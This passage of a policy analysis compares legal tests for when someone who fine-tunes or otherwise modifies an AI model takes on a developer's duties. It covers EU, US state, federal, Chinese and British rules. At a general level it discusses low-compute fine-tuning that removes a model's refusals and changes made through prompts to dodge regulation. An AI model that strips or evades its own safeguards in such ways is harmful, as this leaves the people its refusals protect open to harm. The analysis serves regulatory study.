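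Neither method is well suited to detecting lost refusals. For CAPA, Pacchiardi and colleagues advise testers to look only at the probabilities of the answer labels, such as A, B and C, and rescale them to add up to one. If a model was about to refuse, most of its probability would be on other words, which this step would discard. Two models could then score as nearly identical even though one would have refused and the other answered.

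### Predicting change from the modification itself

Testing every derivative would be a burden, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider predicting the change from features of the modification, such as its cost, the compute used, the amount and variety of data, and how far the weights moved. For quantised models, the main feature is the number of bits per weight after quantisation.

They propose an experiment for each common method, in which researchers would systematically vary the method's features, apply it to several models and measure how much the capability profiles changed. If the features predicted the change well, a regulator could translate a limit on behaviour into a limit on bits or tokens. In their example, researchers quantise three older models, including GPT-2, to eight, six and four bits. If the eight-bit copies consistently stayed close to the originals, someone like Cedar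 could rely on that result without running any tests.

The study describes these experiments but reports no results from them. It also sets no threshold for either approach, because its authors regard setting one as a policy choice that needs data on how many models each possible limit would cover.

Pacchiardi and colleagues are more doubtful about firm guarantees. In principle, Alder could calculate before release the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change its model's behaviour, but they know of no technique for this and are sceptical that anyone will develop one soon.

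Later evidence gives a further reason to doubt tests based on compute or data. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) fine-tuned nine models with four amounts of data and repeated each combination 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs. In one case, a model trained to detect false answers fell below the required score in about one run in five. Those runs differed only in their random seed, so no limit on compute or data could have separated the failures from the successes.

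Choi and colleagues' results show why one good test result is weak evidence that a training procedure will work when a firm repeats it. They measured performance on a task, though, and refusals may not vary as much between runs. If a procedure failed 5% of the time, 59 runs in a row would all succeed about once in 20 attempts. Someone who wanted 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 5% would therefore need about 59 successful runs in a row. A company that fine-tunes models for thousands of customers could afford that many runs, but Birch probably could not. None of the 300 model cards that Choi and colleagues surveyed reported how often training failed.

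### Compute plus a search for consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but also treat a firm as a provider if a structured search finds that its modification creates or increases a major risk. Extensive evidence to the contrary can rebut provider status on either ground. They accept that one third may seem high, but think a high figure is justifiable if firms always carry out the search as well.

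The search draws on failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. The modifier considers everyone the model could affect. Birch's list might include a tenant who misses a deadline because of a wrong date, a landlord falsely accused of a crime in a letter, and a stranger who uses the model to forge documents. Birch would then ask whether its training had made any of these outcomes more likely.

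A firm that trained a model on well-chosen industrial data would normally not become a provider, but one that used news reports about named people might, because the model could generate false accusations against those people. Anyone who changed the weights to disable refusals would also become a provider, however little compute the change took.

The search also applies to changes that don't alter the weights. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would rarely matter, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might. Including such changes makes the test harder to avoid. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that firms may change a high-risk system through prompts rather than fine-tuning, even if the effect would be the same, so that they can argue they have not substantially modified it.

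Hacker and Holweg do not think every serious harm should make someone a model provider. They describe a factory where workers get hurt because its AI assistant relies on outdated maintenance manuals. A test of the model would not find the fault, because its answers would match the manuals. They think ordinary liability law gives the factory's supplier a better reason to choose the right documents.

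The proposal's weakest part is its reliance on foresight. Hacker and Holweg argue that small fine-tunes can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly, but a firm can only list the consequences it thinks of. Birch would have no obvious reason to suspect that training on tenancy letters had weakened the model's refusals about weapons. It would need to run a safety test to find out, but the proposal does not require full testing for modifications that look minor.

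Their treatment of mixed results is also doubtful. They would regard a modification as insubstantial if it reduced several risks and increased only one, provided the reduced risks were the most relevant to the model's purpose. More accurate legal advice could then outweigh weaker refusals of requests about weapons, even though better legal advice does not protect the people those weapons could harm.

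The test can also burden firms that improve safety. Hacker and Holweg treat reinforcement learning from human feedback as generally substantial because it can reshape how a model weighs competing values. But developers also use this training to teach models to refuse harmful requests, so a firm that added safeguards this way would become a provider unless it showed that the risks had not increased.

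They would reduce the burden by creating a middle level of duties, between those of a full provider and none. A firm that made a substantial modification would have to evaluate the risks in proportion to the change, while one that made a minor modification would only have to carry out the search and keep records. Small firms could use templates and codes of conduct. The Commission's guidelines contain no such middle category.

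### Product liability for modifiers

A modifier with no duties under the AI Act can still be liable for harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI. According to Hacker and Holweg, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available counts as a manufacturer.

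One proposal is that whoever becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also be the new manufacturer under the directive. The directive relies on product-safety law to define a substantial modification, and on this view the AI Act is the more specific safety law for AI. Firms would then have one definition to follow instead of two.

The proposal's effect depends on how the AI Act identifies providers. If the Commission's compute rule determines who is a provider, someone who removes a model's safeguards using little compute is not one, and strictly matching the two laws' definitions would mean that this person is not a manufacturer either. The EU's general product-safety rules would be more likely to cover such a person, because their test is whether an unforeseen change created a different hazard or increased the risk. Matching the definitions therefore helps injured people only if lawmakers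 also adopt something like Hacker and Holweg's search for a modification's consequences.

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. A new manufacturer is liable only for defects connected with the part it changed. If the base model and the modification both contributed to the harm, the injured person may be able to claim the full amount from either company.

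Comparing the two versions requires a copy of the original to test. Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository where developers would deposit reference copies of their models. If a developer had not deposited one, a new law could presume that its base model was at fault unless the developer proved otherwise.

Other harms, such as defamation and discrimination, come under national law. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew that an automatic search suggestion was defamatory. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply the same principle to firms that fine-tune language models. If they do, Birch might have to correct its service after a landlord complains of a false accusation.

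### Regulating modifiers or original developers

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to reduce the risks from modification: putting duties on modifiers, putting them on original developers, or clarifying existing law and issuing voluntary guidance.

Duties on modifiers would let a regulator act directly against the person who made a model dangerous. These duties could include registration, updated documentation, safety tests and incident reports. But the regulator would have to oversee a large and varied group, from hobbyists to multinationals. Compliance costs would fall hardest on small firms, and some would ignore the rules because they expected no enforcement. There may also be too few specialists to produce and check so many safety assessments, and modifiers may not know enough about the base model to assess it.

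Duties on original developers would apply to far fewer companies, most of them with more money and expertise. The law could require Alder to test foreseeable modifications, leave a safety margin for them and tell modifiers which changes are dangerous. If Alder offered fine-tuning as a service, the law could also require it to vet customers and watch for prohibited training data. Williams and colleagues give the example of capping fine-tuning at 10% of the original compute. That cap would not have stopped any of the low-compute methods for removing refusals.

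Many of these measures are impractical once anyone can download the weights. The regulator might also have no power over a modifier who caused harm. A company could set up a subsidiary to do training the law forbade the parent to do. Developers might respond by banning useful modifications or keeping detailed records of their customers' conversations.

Relying on liability law and guidance would avoid new burdens on firms that cause no harm. Courts can also deal with dangers that nobody foresaw. But an injured person may be unable to prove which company's mistake caused the harm, and case law develops slowly. Guidance depends on thousands of small developers choosing to follow it.

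Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and having any rules for original developers cover foreseeable modifications. They would add duties for modifiers only if harm continued despite these measures. They are cautious partly because they found surprisingly few verifiable cases of a modified model causing harm, though they note that the link is hard to prove.

If such duties became necessary, they suggest three questions to decide who should have them:

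- Does the law already regulate the original model?
- Did the modifier significantly alter its safeguards, either intentionally or knowingly?
- If not, does the modifier have other reasons to think the change could create an unacceptable risk?

Such reasons could include the original developer's warnings, a marked improvement on dangerous tasks or heavy use of compute. A modifier covered by these questions would have to register, then show that the risk remained acceptable or that the modifier had reduced it. Like Amazon's rule against deliberate removal, the word "knowingly" gives firms a reason not to test their models. The last question would still cover some firms that ignored clear warnings.

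Aviation regulators already use a similar arrangement. A company that wants to make a major change to a certified aircraft must show that the whole aircraft remains safe, whereas minor changes face less scrutiny. The comparison supports testing a modified model as a whole. But aviation regulators approve the original design first and deal with far fewer people making modifications, and an aircraft can't be copied and shared online.

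### Three modifications under each test

Suppose three firms modify Alder's 70-billion-weight model, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The first trains it on 200 million tokens of medical text. The second removes its refusals by training it on two million tokens of harmful requests and helpful answers. The third trains it on six trillion tokens to teach it new languages. Each firm adjusts all the weights. The table gives the probable results.

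| Test | Medical fine-tune | Safeguards removed | Language extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of original compute | 0.0013% | 0.000013% | 40% |
| One-third rule | Not a provider | Not a provider | Provider |
| Capability profile | Small change | Almost no change | Depends on the languages tested |
| CAPA | Lower agreement on medical questions | High agreement | Lower agreement in the new languages |
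| Prediction from compute and data | Small change | Almost no change | Large change |
| Hacker and Holweg's provider test | Provider if the search finds a major new risk | Provider | Provider, because of compute |
| Manufacturer, if the same test applies | Same answer as above | Yes | Yes |
| Williams and colleagues' questions for modifiers | Probably no duties, without warning signs | Duties | Probably duties, because of compute |
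| Duty on Alder to plan for foreseeable changes | Applies | Applies | Less likely to apply |

The language extension falls under the one-third rule, but the resulting duties would do little for safety. The total compute is 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so the firm would have a provider's ordinary documentation duties but would not have to check whether the model's refusals work in the new languages. Under Williams and colleagues' proposal, it would have to show that the risk was acceptable, which would give it a reason to check.

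The main danger with the medical model is bad advice to patients, which none of the tests for a new model measures well. The fine-tuned version may give better advice than the original and still cause more harm, because doctors and patients trust it more. Product liability would cover a resulting injury if the firm counted as a manufacturer. Once the EU's rules on high-risk systems apply, they could also require an assessment of the finished product if the firm sold the model as part of a medical device.

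Tests that measure the size of the change would barely detect the version without safeguards, as OpenAI's results with gpt-oss suggest. The proposals that cover it are based directly on safeguards or harmful consequences. A regulator could enforce such a rule against a company with an address, but an anonymous uploader would not register or carry out a risk assessment, so in that case the duty on Alder matters most.

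## How the United States, China and the United Kingdom treat modified models

Under the EU guidelines, a modifier's duties depend mainly on how its training compute compares with the original developer's. American state laws on the largest models instead use a fixed compute threshold together with the developer's revenue. China regulates services offered to the public, and a British offence depends on the purpose for which someone made or adapted a model.

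### Derivatives in California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed unusually detailed rules on derivatives in SB 1047 in August 2024, but the bill never became law because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The final text, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defines a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million.

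A fine-tuned version of a covered model became a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever fine-tuned it became its developer, with a developer's full duties. Lesser fine-tuning produced a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer kept some responsibility. The term also included unmodified copies, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. Dogwood's app would have contained a derivative even though Dogwood changed no weights.

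The limit for fine-tuning was fixed at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, whereas the EU's is one third of the compute used to train the original model. The fixed limit equalled 30% of the training compute for an original model trained with 10²⁶ operations, but only 3% for one trained with 10²⁷. The compute limit would usually have mattered more than the cost limit, because 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $34 million under the Commission's assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chip and an assumed rent of two dollars an hour per chip.

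The final text appears to contain a drafting mistake. A copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. At two dollars an hour, $10 million buys about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, so on a literal reading only fine-tunes between those two amounts were derivatives. Birch's cheap fine-tune of a covered model would have been neither a covered model nor a derivative, although an exact copy of the same model would have been a derivative. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, described the July version as including all copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The sponsors probably added the cost condition to both definitions but needed it in only one.

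SB 1047 gave the original developer duties over what others might do to its model. Before training, the developer had to write a safety protocol describing how its tests would assess the risks of later modifications, expressly including the removal of safeguards. Before release, it had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would do so. For a developer of open weights, these duties would have made a test like OpenAI's on gpt-oss almost compulsory.

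### The objections and the sponsors' changes

Open-weight developers, including Meta, objected that the bill would hold them responsible for what strangers did. Alder cannot supervise Cedar the way the provider of a closed model supervises its customers. If Alder expected someone to make a dangerous version, its only safe option might have been to keep the weights private.

The final text addressed part of this objection. Alder would have had to take reasonable care, but not to guarantee that nobody would misuse a derivative. It would have needed the ability to shut down only the derivatives it controlled, which excluded copies on other people's machines. Harm would not have counted if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But the main difficulty remained, because the ban on release depended on the risk from derivatives whether or not the developer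 controlled them.

The sponsors of SB 1047 changed its definitions several times. An early draft, summarised by LegiPlex, let a developer claim a "limited duty exemption" before training if the model was not a derivative, but the final bill had no such exemption. Another early version covered any model expected to match what 10²⁶ operations would have achieved in 2024, even if its developer used less compute. The sponsors replaced that test with the compute threshold and the $100 million cost condition. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thought this severely weakened the bill.

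A California State Assembly committee analysed a later version, which contained the limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning but no cost condition. The sponsors then added the $10 million condition. These changes made it easier for firms to tell whether the bill covered them, and relieved Alder of responsibility for anyone who retrained its model on a very large scale. They did little about cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals, the change open-weight developers could least prevent.

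Newsom argued in his veto message that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's next law on large models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and drops the category of derivatives. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes compute from the first training run and from any fine-tuning, other later training or other "material modifications" the developer makes to an earlier model.

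SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Each developer is therefore judged on its own compute. If Alder used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and Birch uses 10²⁰ to fine-tune it, Alder is a frontier developer and Birch is not. This would be true even if Birch were one of the world's richest companies, because SB 53's revenue test only adds duties for firms that are already frontier developers.

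If two unrelated firms together train a model past the threshold, there may be no one responsible for it. Suppose Alder trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and Birch adds 2 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold, but neither firm has used that much itself. If Alder had done the additional training, it would have become a frontier developer.

Cursor's Composer 2 appears to exceed the EU's one-third threshold, but it might not meet California's. Cursor's own training took about three times as many operations as Kimi K2.5's, so it would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ only if Kimi K2.5's training had taken at least 3.3 × 10²⁵.

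California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a short transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers the model's intended uses, its languages and any general restrictions on use. "Large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also publish a framework for managing such risks that explains how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Large developers therefore set their own test, within limits, and apply it to their own modifications. SB 53 does not require anyone to publish anything when Birch modifies the model.

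SB 53 also does not expressly require the original developer to test what others could do to a released model. It requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification. A developer must report unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights if it results in death or injury, but it is unclear how this applies to open weights. If Alder's licence allows any modification, then no modification is unauthorised, but if it forbids removing safeguards, as Amazon's does for Ergo, a version without them might count as unauthorised.

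New York's RAISE Act now has almost the same wording as California's SB 53. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws as identical in scope except for a few qualifiers in New York's. The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

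The first version of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) went further on modified models. It treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the final training run cost more than $5 million in compute. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. However, the duties applied only to a "large developer", one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A leading laboratory would therefore have had the same duties for its own small distilled model as for its largest one, but a start-up that distilled a frontier model for $6 million would have had none.

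That version also required developers to test whether modifying a model could increase the risk of critical harm, and forbade releases that created an unreasonable risk. A developer was responsible for harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. This gave Alder a clearer defence than SB 1047 did, although it is easy to foresee that someone will remove refusals from open weights.

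The 2026 amendment repealed all of this. It also replaced the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

| Question | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | RAISE Act, first version (2025) | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
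| When does fine-tuning matter? | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million, it creates a new covered model | No separate rule | It counts towards 10²⁶ operations |
| Does a distilled model count? | No separate rule | Yes, if its final training run cost over $5 million | No separate rule |
| Who has the duties? | Whoever trained the model or fine-tuned it above the limits | A developer that spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | A person whose own compute meets the threshold; more duties above $500 million in revenue |
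| Must the original developer consider other people's modifications? | Yes, with reasonable care | Yes, in its safety tests | No express duty |

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act also requires an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes its thresholds as "materially identical" to those in the other two states. A small firm that fine-tunes a frontier model is therefore outside all three laws.

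Birch may still have duties under a different Californian law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI systems offered to the public to post a summary of their training data. Anyone who substantially modifies such a system counts as a developer, and substantial modification includes fine-tuning that materially changes how the system works or performs. The law has no compute or revenue threshold, so Birch might have to describe its tenancy letters, but it would not have to test whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

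### Federal bills and preemption

Congress has considered replacing the state frontier laws with a national law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The House referred it to committee the same day, and by September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action.

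The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also counts fine-tuning, but it is less clear about whose compute matters. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold, whereas the state laws expressly refer to the computing power that person has used. The natural reading is still that Birch's small fine-tune does not qualify, but a regulator could argue that Birch has trained a frontier model and that the total includes Alder's original run.

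The bill's definition of a "substantial modification" is more unusual. It means a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, such as releasing the weights or enabling a new fine-tuning capability. A company that had offered a frontier model only as a service would therefore have to publish a new transparency report when it released the weights, even if the weights were unchanged. This trigger is sensible because open release changes what other people can do to a model. Meta adopted a similar rule in its April 2026 framework.

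The definition fits less well with the bill's rule on counting compute, which refers to fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification". Releasing weights uses no training compute, so the same term serves two different purposes. The bill would leave the detailed criteria to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write them. The Under Secretary could also raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less compute, those models could fall outside the law.

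The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the duties would increase with a firm's revenue and its spending on AI development. A "large" frontier developer would be one that had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier developer's development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could stop Alder from distributing its weights, but it would not recover Cedar's copy. The Secretary could not issue such an order against Cedar, because Cedar would not be a frontier developer.

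If Congress passed the bill, states could no longer set their own requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people use and deploy AI. The bill would probably block a state duty on developers to report on dangerous derivatives, but not a state offence of using a modified model for fraud.

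In September, senators were negotiating a separate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care could matter more for derivatives than any compute threshold, because a court might ask whether a developer should have foreseen that people would remove a model's safeguards.

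### Chinese filing rules

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China, but not to firms that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A service capable of influencing public opinion or mobilising people must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Measures set no compute threshold, so a small firm's public chatbot can need a filing while a much larger model used only inside a company does not.

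The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, distinguishes between filing a model and registering an application built on one. If an application directly calls a model that another firm has already filed, through an API or by other means, its operator can register it with the regulator's local branch. The operator must display the model's name and filing number. The regulator reported that in 2024 local branches registered 105 such applications and 238 services completed the fuller filing.

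Suppose Alder has filed its model in China. Dogwood could register its housing app because the app calls Alder's model unchanged. Birch's position is less certain, but it would probably need its own filing before offering the tenancy model to the public, however little compute it used. A service that runs on fine-tuned weights does not "directly call" the filed model in the ordinary sense, and Alder's assessment did not cover the answers Birch's version gives.

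The assessment for such a filing can detect the accidental loss of refusals. In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a technical document on how to carry it out. The document called for a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and for the model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. Firms building on someone else's foundation model were to choose one that had completed filing. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025.

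The Measures also require providers to use foundation models from lawful sources. If Birch's copy of a model breached the original licence, a regulator might question whether its source was lawful, so breaching a private licence could also have regulatory consequences. But the Measures regulate services, so they may not apply to Cedar if it only uploads weights for others to run.

### The proposed Chinese export controls

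On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or APIs. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure.

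The exemption clearly helps someone who passes on an unchanged public model, but it is harder to apply to a new derivative. Suppose a firm in Shanghai fine-tunes a public model on private data and sends the result to a customer in Singapore. On an ordinary reading, the exemption would cover the public base model but not the firm's unpublished changes to its weights, so the firm would need a licence if the new version fell within one of the 23 categories. The distinction is especially clear for an adapter, because its file contains only what the firm has added.

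Publishing the derivative as open source may not avoid the problem, because the new weights are not public until the firm releases them. The simplified procedure for open-source exports would also have little purpose if every open release were automatically exempt. Once the firm had lawfully published the derivative, others could presumably pass it on under the exemption. A developer in Berlin who downloaded the same base model and fine-tuned it there would not be exporting anything from China.

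Many derivatives, such as a tenancy model, would probably need no licence in any case, because the ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. A derivative specialised in a restricted technology would be a harder case, and the final list will have to specify whether the public status of a base model extends to later versions.

### The British offence and its EU counterpart

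The United Kingdom has no general statute on AI models, and its most direct rule on modified models comes from criminal law. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

The offence depends on what the model is for. Anyone who trains a small adapter for this purpose on a home computer commits it, as does anyone who knowingly keeps or distributes the adapter. Neither the amount of compute nor the base model's licence makes a difference, so a permissive licence such as MIT gives no defence. The developer of a general image model does not commit the offence merely because someone else could adapt the model, since the developer did not make it for that use.

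Prosecutors have to prove the purpose, which can be easy when the training images, the file's name or the uploader's description reveal it. It is harder when a model tuned to produce sexual images of adults also produces illegal images on request, because its maker may claim to have intended only the lawful use. The offence is also poorly suited to accidents, because a firm that weakens an image model's safeguards through ordinary fine-tuning has not adapted the model for abuse.

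Developers who want to check for such accidents face a legal obstacle, because a successful test would create an illegal image. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers, including AI companies and child-protection organisations, check whether models can produce such images. This would help developers test their base models and let an approved body examine a suspicious derivative.

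The EU's nearest counterpart to the British offence is the Digital Omnibus's December 2026 ban on systems that produce such images. The ban isn't limited to systems intended for that purpose, so a company could breach it by carelessly leaving out reasonable safeguards. The British offence is wider in that it covers possession of the tool, while the EU ban applies to placing systems on the market and using them.

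### Compute, size and purpose as legal triggers

The table applies the three triggers separately to four modifications of a very large open-weight model. The compute column uses the threshold in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the size column uses the revenue test in those laws, and the purpose column uses the British offence.

| Modification | Modifier's own compute meets the 10²⁶ threshold? | Revenue above $500 million? | Adapted for child abuse images? |
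|---|---|---|---|
| Birch trains it on tenancy letters | No | No | No |
| A large company adds 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations of general training | Yes | Yes | No |
| A large company cheaply removes the refusals | No | Yes | No |
| A hobbyist trains an adapter to make abuse images | No | No | Yes |

Under the American state laws, only the heavy retraining in the second row creates duties. Revenue alone creates none, so neither Birch nor the large company that removes refusals has these duties. A law could instead impose safety tests on every modifier above a certain size. This would cover companies able to pay for the tests. Counting affiliates' revenue, as SB 53 does, would stop a parent company from avoiding the tests by using a small subsidiary. But the law would also burden a large bank that fine-tuned a model to sort its post, and it would exempt every hobbyist.

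Purpose is the only one of the three that covers hobbyists. It works well for abuse images because there is no lawful market for a tool made to produce them. It would work less well for chemistry or computer security, where a company and a criminal might train nearly identical models for different reasons. A ban on models adapted to find software flaws would criminalise the people who fix those flaws. Lawmakers could limit the offence to people who intend an attack, but prosecutors would then often have to wait for evidence of that intent.
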